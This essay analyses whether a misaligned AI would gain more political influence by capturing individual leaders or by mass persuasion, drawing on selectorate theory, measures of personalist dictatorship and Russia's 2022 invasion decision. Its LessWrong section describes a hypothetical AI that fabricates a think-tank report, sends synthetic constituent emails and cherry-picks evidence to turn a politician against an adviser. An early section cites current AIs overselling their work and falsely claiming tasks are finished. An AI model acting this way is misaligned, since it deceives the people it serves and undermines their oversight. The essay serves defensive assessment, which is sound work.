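# Whether capturing a few leaders beats mass persuasion as a route to influence for misaligned AI

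## The two routes and what has to be compared

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system sought political influence, it would have two broad routes. It could win over a few powerful people, such as a head of government, a minister or a general, or it could try to shift the opinions of millions of voters. Which route is more dangerous depends on the country and the system's goals. Anyone protecting a government with limited money and staff needs to know which to prioritise, because defences against one route, such as rules on how a president's office uses AI, do little against the other, which calls for measures such as labels on AI-written posts.

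AI companies train their systems on data and feedback instead of writing out every rule, so they cannot look up which goals a system has ended up with. Current systems are arguably already mildly misaligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives examples from everyday use, mostly on large or difficult tasks, of systems that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. Many people disagree, especially employees of AI companies, and hold that today's systems really try to do what they should. A coding assistant that hides an unfinished job is very different from a system that schemes for influence over a cabinet, and the political worry is mostly about more capable successors.

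The usual argument for why such a system would care about politics is that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that highly intelligent agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans, as a means to whatever final goal they had. Most projects are easier with more computing hardware and fewer people who can switch the system off. Governments influence both, since they write safety rules, approve data centres, buy AI for ministries and armies, and can order a company to withdraw a model. This gives an AI a motive to seek political influence, but leaves open whether it would find politics a faster way to gain power than, say, hacking or making money.

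Capture here means lasting influence over a decision-maker, strong enough that the decisions serve the influencer's aims. The leader need not know about it; a president who acts each morning on an AI's briefing may think of the system as an excellent member of staff. A minister who believes one false statistic but otherwise goes on as before has not been captured. Mass persuasion means changing the opinions or votes of large numbers of ordinary people. The two can overlap, as when a captured leader wins over the party's voters, or when an AI floods one legislator with synthetic letters from constituents, which counts as attempted capture because the legislator is the target.

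### The leverage argument

The leverage argument for worrying about leaders first is that an AI would gain more influence by winning over a few powerful people than by winning over the public. It has three premises: a few people hold a great deal of power, an AI can study a few people closely, and leaders increasingly ask AI for advice.

In support of the first premise, Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* notes that the three richest men in the world are worth over $1 trillion, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. The first two figures measure money, not control over decisions. The third is more relevant, since a ruler whom voters cannot remove has fewer people to satisfy. Hadshar adds that power is still spread fairly widely in other respects. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) provides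 a direct counter-argument for democracies. It starts from the observation that major policy decisions there need a majority or some form of consensus, so elites must secure mass support to govern. Kunievsky expects AI to make that support much cheaper to shape. The paper is a theoretical model in which the persuaders are human elites, but the need for mass support matters here too. If a leader's power depends on public support, the power an AI gains by winning over that leader is limited by how much support the leader keeps.

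The second premise is about effort. A head of government leaves behind decades of speeches, interviews and votes, and an assistant in daily use would learn much more, including which kinds of evidence this person has found convincing before. Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in the time of GPT-3, several generations of language models ago, gives an early account of why this might matter. Barnes found little sign that short messages change anyone's politics. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and where studies did measure an effect of propaganda, it was around one or two percentage points of the vote. There is an evolutionary reason to expect this, since people whom any stranger could manipulate would have done badly, so few easy tricks should be left. But friends and partners probably influence people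 much more than strangers do, which Barnes attributes to the time they have for personal interaction, the bottleneck on persuasion. An AI that someone talks to for months might have about as much effect as a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

This helps the leverage argument less than it first seems to. A human lobbyist has limited hours and sensibly spends them on ministers, but an AI can run many copies at once and could in principle give months of attentive conversation to everyone who uses it, so it doesn't have to choose. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans. The people they talked to were 6,923 study participants rather than leaders. The audience's attention is still scarce. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that voters' deep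 political beliefs are hard to shift, that people distrust political messages, and that a message has to compete with many others to reach them, whereas participants in one much-discussed set of experiments were paid to sit and talk to the model. A leader's attention is scarcer still, so the comparison depends on whether an AI already has it.

That is the third premise, and there is good evidence that leaders and their staff use AI. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Legislative staff use assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates, a senior US general has described growing close to a chatbot, and a US president has reportedly consulted Grok. This evidence doesn't show that leaders defer to what they read. A staffer may still disagree with a model's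 summary of a bill, and a minister may never use the chatbot their ministry has installed.

Barnes described how a user might come to defer to an AI assistant. If the assistant is reliably right about matters the user can check, the user may come to trust it on matters they cannot check, prefer its advice to that of human friends, and let it decide which news to pass on. Barnes put a 30 percent chance on such an assistant becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. Barnes gave 15 percent to a stronger form of persuasion, in which a person who has been warned that the AI may be lying still has an even chance of coming away trusting it above other sources. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", and they concern society at large, not leaders. The mechanism is more useful than the numbers, and it can work even if the assistant does its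 job well. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, is hopeful about AI advisers and assumes they will give good answers, but worries that nobody may be able to confirm that their advice is wise, and that the interests of the companies building them could bias it.

### The LessWrong exchange

A 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, discussed this mechanism. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that wants to turn a busy politician against a longtime adviser. The AI has credibility because the politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it reports that the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences. A think-tank report with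 impressive graphs, which the AI fabricated, shows that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently poor. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The AI needs almost no eloquence, because the politician sees half a dozen sources agree without realizing that they all lead back to it.

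The post argues that an AI could get most people to accept something slightly outside what their circle would normally entertain, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. This would be enough, because the AI has to succeed only occasionally, on particular decisions, while the humans have to stay alert all the time. The post assumes an AI that is trying hard to plant specific false beliefs, either because it seeks power generally or because a hostile state has tampered with its training. Often the AI would not need to lie outright, because it could mislead people by choosing which true things to mention.

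A commenter was unconvinced, though with low confidence. The commenter wrote that human technical advisers are often quite misaligned too, since they play up the threats that their own field studies and bring political biases, and that politicians trust them too much or too little. The commenter considered this a real problem, but one that has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected AI advice to cause roughly as much trouble, unless events became both too strange for leaders to follow, even with the help of rival advisers, and so dangerous that the simple default course would be catastrophic. The commenter also suspected that developers would not let their models speak freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

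The author replied that the post was about much stronger systems than today's, like those in the forecast *AI 2027*, which outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The author gave two reasons why misaligned human advisers have done limited damage. Each adviser had difficulty influencing many other decision-makers, and the leader still did nearly all of the thinking about whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. An AI that summarises a leader's documents and conversations weakens the second safeguard, because the leader would be checking the adviser with material that the adviser selected. The commenter had also asked for a concrete example of something catastrophic that an AI could persuade someone to do and that human advisers could not already have brought about. The author had no particular guess, but suggested a series of decisions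 that are damaging in combination, including the removal of specific advisers. The commenter accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such strong systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem.

Neither side had measurements of how officials weigh AI advice, and the story of the adviser is invented, but the exchange does narrow the dispute. The record of human advisers is good evidence about an AI that is one of a leader's several competing advisers, but poor evidence about a single model that briefs the leader, the leader's staff and the committee chair whose agreement the leader needs. An assessor of a real government therefore needs to find out how many of the people who must agree to a decision rely on the same model, and how much of what they read passes through it. The post's suggested remedies fit this diagnosis, since they include placing rival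 AIs where they can catch one another's falsehoods and denying a government-wide model one large shared memory.

Another commenter pointed to a British case in which police barred Israeli fans from a football match, citing among other things a previous visit by the team, which an AI had made up. Nobody suggested that the AI was pursuing an aim, but officials still acted on its faulty output. The error came out and the local police chief resigned over it, which is a reason to consider exposure separately.

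### Three aims

The answer also depends on what the AI is trying to bring about.

A misaligned AI may want a new policy adopted, for instance a law that lets AI systems run critical infrastructure without human approval. Everyone whose consent the constitution requires must agree to the law, officials must apply it, and it must stay in force long enough before a later government repeals it. One captured leader may only be able to propose the law. Public opinion can help here because it can put pressure on many politicians at once.

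The AI may instead want to block a policy, such as a bill that would force developers to withdraw any model that fails a safety test. Winning over one person with the power to refuse can be enough, although the AI has to keep its influence over that person for as long as the bill keeps being reintroduced. Suppose a law needs the consent of three people, and an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning over each of them, independently. If all three would otherwise refuse, the AI has to win over all of them to get its law adopted, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If all three would otherwise agree, it can block the law by winning over any one of them, and the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 percent. Institutions that make it hard for an AI to get a law adopted can therefore make it easier for the AI to block one. If the three people share one assistant, and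 either all trust it or all distrust it, both probabilities become 10 percent, which makes adoption a hundred times more likely and blocking less likely.

The last aim is a single irreversible act, such as launching a missile or publishing the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system), which nobody can recall once others have copied them. The AI's influence has to last only a day, or perhaps an hour, and exposing it a week later would not undo the act. The AI doesn't need to capture a leader fully, since one falsehood at the right moment might be enough. The public plays almost no part, except in having chosen who holds the office.

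### Questions for the assessor

For each aim, an assessor can put the same five questions to both routes.

| Question | Capture | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Can the AI win these people over? | Does the leader rely on AI advice, and who else has the leader's ear? | Do the messages reach voters, and do they change minds? |
| What can they decide? | What can the leader do alone, and who can refuse? | Will voters get a say on the matter in time? |
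| Will others carry it out? | Do officials, courts and officers comply? | Do politicians act on the change in opinion? |
| How long does the influence last? | Does the leader stay in office and go on trusting the AI? | Do the new opinions hold until they count? |
| Will anyone find out? | Do staff, rivals or journalists notice? | Do platforms, researchers or opponents notice? |

The list is a way of keeping track and isn't based on an established formula. Some of the answers may also go out of date. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speeds and levels of ability, would still work if someone commanded a vast and very fast AI workforce. An answer to "what can they decide?" taken straight from a constitution may therefore be too reassuring.

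The five answers are related, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give the wrong total. Five even chances multiply to about 3 percent, but the true figure could be far higher because one fact about a leader can make several answers favour the AI. A ruler who appoints every judge and general, for example, can decide more alone, gets more obedience, and has fewer people nearby who would dare to report something odd. Other links reduce the AI's chances, since the more a captured leader does for the AI, the more there is for others to notice. The assessor therefore does better to answer each question on the assumption that the earlier ones have already gone in the AI's favour. For exposure, that means estimating how likely it is once this leader has begun to issue orders of this kind.

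## How many supporters the leader must keep

A captured leader is useful to an AI only while other people keep that leader in office. Selectorate theory is about who those people are and what it takes to keep their support. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, which is the smallest group of supporters the leader must keep to stay in office. In a country where ten million people vote directly for a president and a simple majority wins, S is ten million and W is just over five million. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen senior officials and generals.

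### Rewards and loyalty

In the model, a leader controls a sum of money and wants to stay in office. The leader can spend the money on public goods, which benefit everyone (national defence, courts that work), or on private goods for chosen supporters, such as monopolies and bribes, and keeps whatever is left. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader who has $1,000, where spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. With a coalition of 10, the leader could instead give each member $100, and they would prefer the cash. With a coalition of 100, each member would get $10, so they would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to members of a coalition of 50. According to the theory, this is why leaders who depend on many people put more into effective public policy than leaders who depend on a few.

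The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. A challenger has to lure away some of the leader's coalition by promising them rewards. But once in office, the challenger can pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate, and nobody knows beforehand who will be chosen. A defector's chance of a lasting place is therefore W/S. If the leader needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 100,000, the chance is 0.1 percent, so a place that pays $50,000 a year is worth an average of $50 a year to a defector. If the selectorate is 200 nobles, the chance is 50 percent and the average is $25,000. Supporters in the first case have far more to lose by defecting, so the leader can keep them with smaller rewards. That leaves the leader more money to spend freely, including on making up for unpopular decisions.

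Such loyalty lasts only while the leader looks secure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) point out in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that supporters who doubt the leader will last, perhaps because the leader is seriously ill, start looking for their next source of rewards. They may back a rival, organise a coup or stand aside while the public overthrows the regime.

### What W means for a captured leader

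W is the number of supporters the leader must keep, not the number of people an AI must win over. The AI has to win over only the leader, whether W is a hundred or five million, and how hard that is depends on things W does not measure, such as how much the leader relies on AI advice. Once the leader is won over, W affects how freely they can do what the AI wants without losing office.

Suppose a captured leader adopts a policy that costs every member of the winning coalition $1,000, for instance through higher electricity bills after the government has promised cheap power to data centres. If the leader has to compensate them to keep their loyalty, this costs $100,000 for a coalition of 100 and $1 billion for a coalition of a million. Most rulers could find $100,000 without anyone noticing, but $1 billion would probably need a line in the national budget. The leader with the large coalition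 could instead offer a public good, such as better hospitals, but this is also expensive and hard to target at the people who lost out.

The example assumes that each member loses the same amount in both countries, which will often be wrong. Removing human reviewers from an obscure approval process may not harm most voters in any way they notice, so a president with millions of supporters could do it about as freely as a dictator. A small coalition may also consist of the people who would lose most. If the policy hands the work of the security services to an AI, and the 100 members run those services, each might lose $10 million, and the bill is again $1 billion. The assessor therefore needs an estimate of each member's loss as well as the number of members.

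A leader's need to keep many supporters protects much less against an AI that wants a single irreversible act than against one that wants a new policy, because supporters have years to resent a policy but can punish the act only after it is done. Fear of losing office also restrains a leader only if the leader foresees how supporters will react, and an AI that briefs the leader can play that reaction down.

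W also affects how much mass persuasion would add. If an AI convinced a million coalition members that the policy costs them $500 each instead of $1,000, the leader could spend $500 million less to keep their support. With a coalition of 100, persuading the public would save the leader almost nothing, unless the public was close to revolt. So the two routes can reinforce each other in a democracy, but an AI that has captured the ruler of a small-coalition state has less use for public opinion.

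### Aid in exchange for policy

Nobody has data on AI systems obtaining policies from rulers. The nearest evidence concerns governments that buy policies with foreign aid. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models aid as a trade in which the recipient's leader adopts a policy that the country's people dislike, in return for money that helps the leader stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can compensate its members for the policy by giving them some of the aid as private goods. A leader with a large coalition relies more on public goods, which are a less efficient way to compensate supporters. Small-coalition leaders should therefore accept less aid for the same policy. In the model, the leaders of both countries gain from the deal and the recipient's citizens lose.

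Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, tested a version of this on aid given between 1960 and 2001 by members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid, but among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more. Both results fit the model if donors first buy concessions from the leaders who sell them most cheaply, and pay more when they need a policy from a leader whose price is higher. But the data only show how much aid each country got, so the price of a concession has to be inferred.

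Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, studied how aid recipients vote in the UN General Assembly. Since the mid-1980s, US law has required the State Department to identify the votes that matter to it, and the US aid agency to consider how countries voted. Democracies sided with the United States in 41 percent of these votes and other countries in only 29 percent, the opposite of what might be expected if autocrats sell their policies for less. Shared values do not seem to explain the gap. Using a statistical model that separates what governments want from the rewards and punishments they expect, Carter and Stone found that democracies disagreed with US positions more than autocracies did. Democracies still voted with the United States more often because American threats and promises were more believable when directed at them. Rewarding a dictator is embarrassing in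 Congress, and cutting off an autocratic ally could bring down a government that Washington needs.

This is a serious problem for the claim that autocrats are the natural sellers, but perhaps less so when the buyer is an AI, which doesn't answer to a Congress. The votes were also low-stakes, since the resolutions were non-binding and all passed comfortably. However, an open bargain works only if the leader believes the other side will pay, and an AI would have to make its promise credible. An AI that works through advice avoids this difficulty, because a leader who thinks a policy is good needs no payment to adopt it. The leader must still keep the supporters who dislike the policy.

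### Measuring W

There is no direct count of how many people a dictator depends on, so researchers use indirect measures. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes the original index. A country gets one point for each of four conditions: the government is not military, the chief executive did not come to power by heredity or in a rigged, unopposed election, the post is open to a wide enough range of people, and parties compete. The total is divided by four to give W, the measure of how many supporters the leader needs, which is always 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. S, the measure of how many people have a say in choosing the leader, has three possible values and depends on how the country selects its legislature.

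A score of 0.5 does not mean that a leader needs the support of half the population, or of half of any other group. A civilian regime gets that score if it opens its top post widely but rigs the election and allows no real party competition. The coalition is part of the selectorate, so W should never exceed S, but Bormann and colleagues found that it did in 1,513 of 12,459 cases.

Bormann and colleagues' alternative uses ethnic groups. W is the share of the population whose ethnic group has real representation in the executive, and S is everyone outside the groups that the state actively discriminates against. This gives a continuous scale on which W cannot exceed S. It also counts every member of a represented group as a supporter, even if the group's ministers care little about them. They set both numbers to 1 for countries with no notable ethnic divides, so an ethnically uniform dictatorship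 gets the highest possible score. The correlation between the ethnic W and the original W is only 0.174, so the two can hardly both be good measures of coalition size.

The aid results depend on how coalition size is measured. Bormann and colleagues call the 2009 findings on W "mixed at best" even with the original index. The model implied that aid would rise and then fall as the recipient's coalition grew, but the estimated effect on the logarithm of aid, −0.260 × W + 0.599 × W², falls slightly and then rises. Other things equal, a country with W = 0.5 got about 2 percent more aid than one with W = 0, and a country with W = 1, the democratic end of the scale, got about 40 percent more. With the ethnic measure, larger coalitions went with less aid.

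Bormann and colleagues also reran a test of which countries receive any US aid, taken from *The Logic of Political Survival*, the 2003 book that set out the theory in full. With the original index, a larger coalition made aid less likely, but the effect was not statistically significant in the smaller sample that has both measures. With the ethnic index, a larger coalition made aid significantly more likely in that same sample. It is therefore plausible in theory that outsiders buy mainly from small-coalition leaders, but the evidence is shaky.

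*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) replaces the old index with one built from V-Dem, a large project that rates many features of each country's politics. The paper compares the new indicator with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The new indicator generally fits the data better, including among non-democracies alone and democracies alone. This makes it the best starting point for comparing countries, especially dictatorships, which the original index often lumps together. But it gives only a score, and the compensation example needs the number of supporters the leader must keep.

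For a single country, an assessor can count the supporters a leader must keep by listing the people whose departure would bring the leader down and working out what each would lose under a given policy. This number may be much smaller than the official one. Harvard Growth Lab's talk on the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, mentions that a coalition can consist of blocs. If ten clan elders or union leaders can each deliver 100,000 votes, the leader may need to satisfy only those ten people to keep a coalition of a million. The speaker adds that the theory covers companies, where shareholders vote, so the same count could be made for the chief executive of an AI developer.

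A leader can be less constrained by many supporters than by a few. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* argues, against selectorate theory, that a dictator who shares power with many people is safer than one who shares it with a few, because large groups with conflicting interests find it hard to act together. For example, five generals who meet every week may restrain a ruler more than a central committee of 300 does.

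### Is it really coalition size?

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, attacked the statistics behind the theory's main claim, that larger coalitions lead to more public goods. The original W has a correlation of 0.8 with democracy, so a fair test has to separate their effects. The 2003 book tried to do so by controlling only for the part of a country's democracy score that W and S cannot predict. Everything W and democracy have in common then counts as an effect of W. Clarke and Stone proved that this method gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out.

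The error equals the slope of the control variable on W multiplied by the control's own effect on the outcome. In the book's test on national savings, the estimated effect of W was 12.6. The error is 1.01 × −7.74 = −7.8 for democracy and 3.69 × 6.24 = 23.0 for national income, which the book had treated in the same way. Subtracting their sum, 15.2, from 12.6 leaves −2.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clarke and Stone corrected 70 such estimates, of which 28 lost their statistical significance and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times the corrected figure.

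Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical point and ran new tests without residuals. W had a significant effect, as predicted, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. This is a substantial answer, but Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical because the measures of W and S are so poor. None of these tests covers concessions to outsiders. If Clarke and Stone are right, however, the restraint on a leader may come from democracy more broadly, and an assessor should give more weight to a free press and competitive elections than to the number of supporters.

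Gallagher and Hanson object that who belongs to the coalition matters at least as much as how many do. The theory assumes that all members want the same things. China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical scores for W and S through nearly all of the period with data, yet China grew rapidly after its reforms while North Korea stayed poor. Gallagher and Hanson attribute the change in China to a change in the coalition's membership. Deng Xiaoping gave more power to provincial officials who gained from reform, while the size of the ruling group changed little. Membership would matter for a captured leader too. Officials whose careers depend on economic growth, like local officials in reform-era China, might welcome rapid automation that a coalition of trade-union leaders of the same size would reject.

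They also argue that the theory neglects people with no say in choosing the leader. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state-owned firms laid off over 30 million people. The authorities expanded welfare programmes and often responded to unrest by paying striking workers what they were owed and arresting the organisers. A ruler with a coalition of 100 may therefore have to compensate many more than 100 people, which makes the $100,000 in the example a minimum. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of recent research, Egorov and Sonin (2026) also count mass protests and revolutions, as well as palace coups, among the threats to non-democratic regimes.

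Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, answered part of this criticism by adding the threat of revolution to the model. Gallagher and Hanson reply that a ruler in the amended model still chooses a single overall level of public goods, so better schools always come with a freer press. China has provided better schools without a freer press. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, they raise a more basic doubt about whether S and W mean much where no effective formal rules govern how power changes hands. In a personalist dictatorship, where one ruler controls appointments, policy and the security forces, even a careful count by hand may be mostly guesswork.

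Any count of supporters can also go out of date, because leaders change W themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders tend to widen the coalition when they fear a popular uprising and to shrink it, often through purges, when they fear a coup. The estimated risk of coups and revolts predicted institutional change at least as well as actual ones did, so fear alone can lead leaders to change the coalition. An assessor should treat a series of dismissals of ministers and generals as a warning sign, because each one may leave a captured leader with fewer people to satisfy. An AI adviser that keeps reporting plots would give the leader a reason to continue the dismissals.

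## Whether one ruler decides alone

An AI that has won over a personalist dictator might need nobody else. The political scientist Barbara Geddes sorts dictatorships into four kinds by who holds power. In a party regime, such as Vietnam or Cuba today, several members of the party elite govern together. In a military regime, a group of senior officers governs. In an absolute monarchy, power belongs to the monarch and often, in practice, to the wider royal family. A personalist dictator holds power alone and may settle policy outside any formal body. In Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen says such rulers talk with "their wives, their cousins, or their three buddies" and then agree on how to run the country.

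Power in a repressive regime is not always concentrated in one ruler. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, point out that the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were fully autocratic but relatively institutionalised, while Turkey under Erdoğan combines some features of democracy with highly concentrated rule. How repressive a country is therefore gives little idea of how many people an AI would have to win over.

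### Measuring personalism

The most detailed index of personalism comes from 2018 work by Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. They define personalism as how far a dictator personally controls the key levers of power, unconstrained by bodies such as the military high command or the ruling party's executive committee. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list the eight features that the index records and divide them into two groups.

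| Party and government | Security forces |
|---|---|
| Access to office depends on personal loyalty to the ruler | The ruler personally controls the security apparatus |
| The ruler created a new support party after taking power | The ruler promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire |
| The ruler controls appointments to the party's executive committee | The ruler creates a paramilitary unit, a presidential guard or a new loyal force |
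| That committee does not exist or only approves the ruler's decisions | The ruler imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

A statistical model, of a kind used to score tests, turns the eight answers into a number between 0 and 1, giving more weight to the features that best separate powerful rulers from constrained ones. Each dictator gets a new score every year, whereas Geddes's original classification gave a regime one label for as long as it lasted. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* treats personalism, party dominance and military rule as three separate scales, so a regime can be high on two at once. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that personalism rises quickly in a dictator's first years and more slowly after about 20, and that new dictators tend to concentrate on the armed forces before the party. An assessment from a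 ruler's second year may therefore be badly out of date by the tenth.

Blattman and colleagues put the current number of personalist dictatorships at "a few dozen", depending on the measure. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, citing Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, reports that the personalist share of all dictatorships rose from 23 percent in 1988 to 40 percent by the mid-2010s. V-Dem counted 92 autocracies in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. If the share is still 40 percent, about 37 of those autocracies are personalist.

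The number of people living under such rulers is much less certain. It is at most 5.8 billion, or 72 percent of humanity, which is how many lived in autocracies of all kinds in 2024 according to the V-Dem figures in Democracy Without Borders' *Autocracies outnumber democracies for the first time in 20 years*. The total depends mostly on whether China is counted. Science Norway names seven countries that have become personalist dictatorships: Russia, Belarus, China, North Korea, Eritrea, Venezuela and Nicaragua. Together they have roughly 1.6 billion inhabitants, or about 0.2 billion without China, where the Communist Party still formally rules but Xi Jinping has gathered power around himself.

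Researchers disagree about many other cases too. Blattman and colleagues compared six measures of personalism and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, mostly around 0.2. Measures of autocracy correlate much more closely, at 0.73 to 0.92. All six personalism measures broadly classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist, but they differ on Mao's China and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. The choice of measure can change a study's result. When Blattman and colleagues tested whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly than other autocracies, they found a significant difference in three of their seven main comparisons. A country's place on a single index is therefore weak evidence about who could refuse its ruler.

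### Which autocracies start wars

Decisions about war give some idea of what happens when nobody can restrain a ruler, because many rulers have faced them. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, studied which governments started military disputes, including threats of force as well as wars, between pairs of countries from 1946 to 1999. Weeks sorted autocracies by whether regime insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or military officers. Weeks scored personalism by the share of "yes" answers to the questions behind Geddes's original classification.

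Civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more likely overall to start conflicts than democracies. Military juntas and personalist regimes, whether led by a civilian or an officer, started more. Weeks argues that party officials in civilian regimes can punish a leader for a reckless war and are sceptical of force. Officers in juntas can also punish a leader, but they are more willing to use force. In a personalist regime, no group can reliably restrain or remove the leader.

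This partly supports the idea that a captured personalist ruler could act with little resistance. But Weeks also argues that the people who become personalist rulers tend to be readier to use force. Some of their extra wars would then come from ambition, and a peaceful dictator captured by an AI would not be equally free to start one. The juntas also weaken the support, since they share power and still fight more. If an AI wanted something that most generals already favour, having to satisfy ten of them would be little protection. Military regimes may also be more common in countries with dangerous neighbours, in which case part of the difference is not due to who decides.

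### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

On 21 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin gathered Russia's Security Council, which includes the prime minister, senior ministers and the heads of the intelligence services, in front of television cameras. He asked the members one at a time whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent states. All of them agreed. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, became flustered and said he supported making the regions part of Russia, and Putin told him this was not the question. The next day the upper house of parliament voted unanimously to let the president use troops abroad. The full invasion began on 24 February.

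Those meetings formally approved existing plans. According to later press reports, Putin had consulted only a handful of people, mainly security officials such as the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reportedly learned of the invasion only hours before it began, too late to argue against it. Russia's central bank still had about $300 billion in places where Western governments could freeze it, which may mean that its managers had no warning either.

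Putin expected to win easily in Ukraine. In Science Norway, the political scientist Jacob Nyrup says that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and other intelligence services had given him inaccurate information because nobody who works for Putin wants to report that things are going badly. This is plausible, but fear of Putin cannot fully explain the mistake, because many Western officials, who did not work for him, also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

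Under the Russian constitution, the upper house has to approve the use of troops abroad, so it could have refused. The Security Council could have advised against the plan, though it could not overrule the president. Neither body did anything to slow the decision.

A ruler with firm aims is easy to push further toward them but hard to dissuade. An AI that wrote Putin's intelligence summaries in 2021 could have made the invasion of Ukraine more likely by leaving out signs that Ukrainians would fight. Talking him out of the war would have been much harder. In July 2021 he had published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He also reportedly turned down a deal, recommended by his longtime aide Dmitry Kozak, that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO, though the Kremlin denies this.

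### Are personalist rulers the easiest to capture?

One argument for targeting a ruler who decides alone is that a misaligned AI would have only one person to win over, and nobody else could then refuse. Consistent with this, Blattman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such rulers may be more susceptible to special interests.

Such rulers may also need an AI adviser more than most leaders do, because their officials hide bad news. Nyrup cites the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, who thought he was popular, held a referendum on staying in power in 1988 and lost. Officials also hid bad news from Mao during the Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people. A dictator who knows this history has good reason to want information from a source other than frightened officials. An AI could provide it by checking harvest reports against satellite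 pictures, and he would trust the AI more each time it caught an official lying.

But a ruler who trusts nobody may not trust an AI either, particularly one that a foreign company built. Courtiers have reason to feed this suspicion, because they lose influence when a new adviser gains it, and a security chief who finds a single fabricated report can use it to get rid of a rival. Courtiers also control what reaches the ruler. Putin has said that he does not own a smartphone, so an AI could hardly build a relationship with him through daily conversation. It would have to work through the officials who prepare his papers, which could be easy if they already use AI to write them. Those officials are therefore the people to protect from its influence.

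Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a 15 percent chance of winning over the leader of a party regime, and that this leader would then have a 20 percent chance of getting the AI's preferred policy past the other party leaders. The AI's total chance of success is 3 percent. A personalist ruler, once won over, gets the policy adopted 90 percent of the time. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning over this ruler, its total chance is 9 percent, three times as high. If suspicion and hostile courtiers reduce the chance of winning over the ruler to 2 percent, the total falls to 1.8 percent, which is lower than for the party regime. There is no good data on how likely either leader is to be captured.

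### Dictators and their viziers

Suspicion of advisers also affects whom a ruler appoints. Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* explains why a ruler might prefer a mediocre chief minister, or vizier. Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, an enemy of the ruler invites the vizier to join a plot. An able vizier can better judge whether the plot will succeed, and so is more likely to join if it will.

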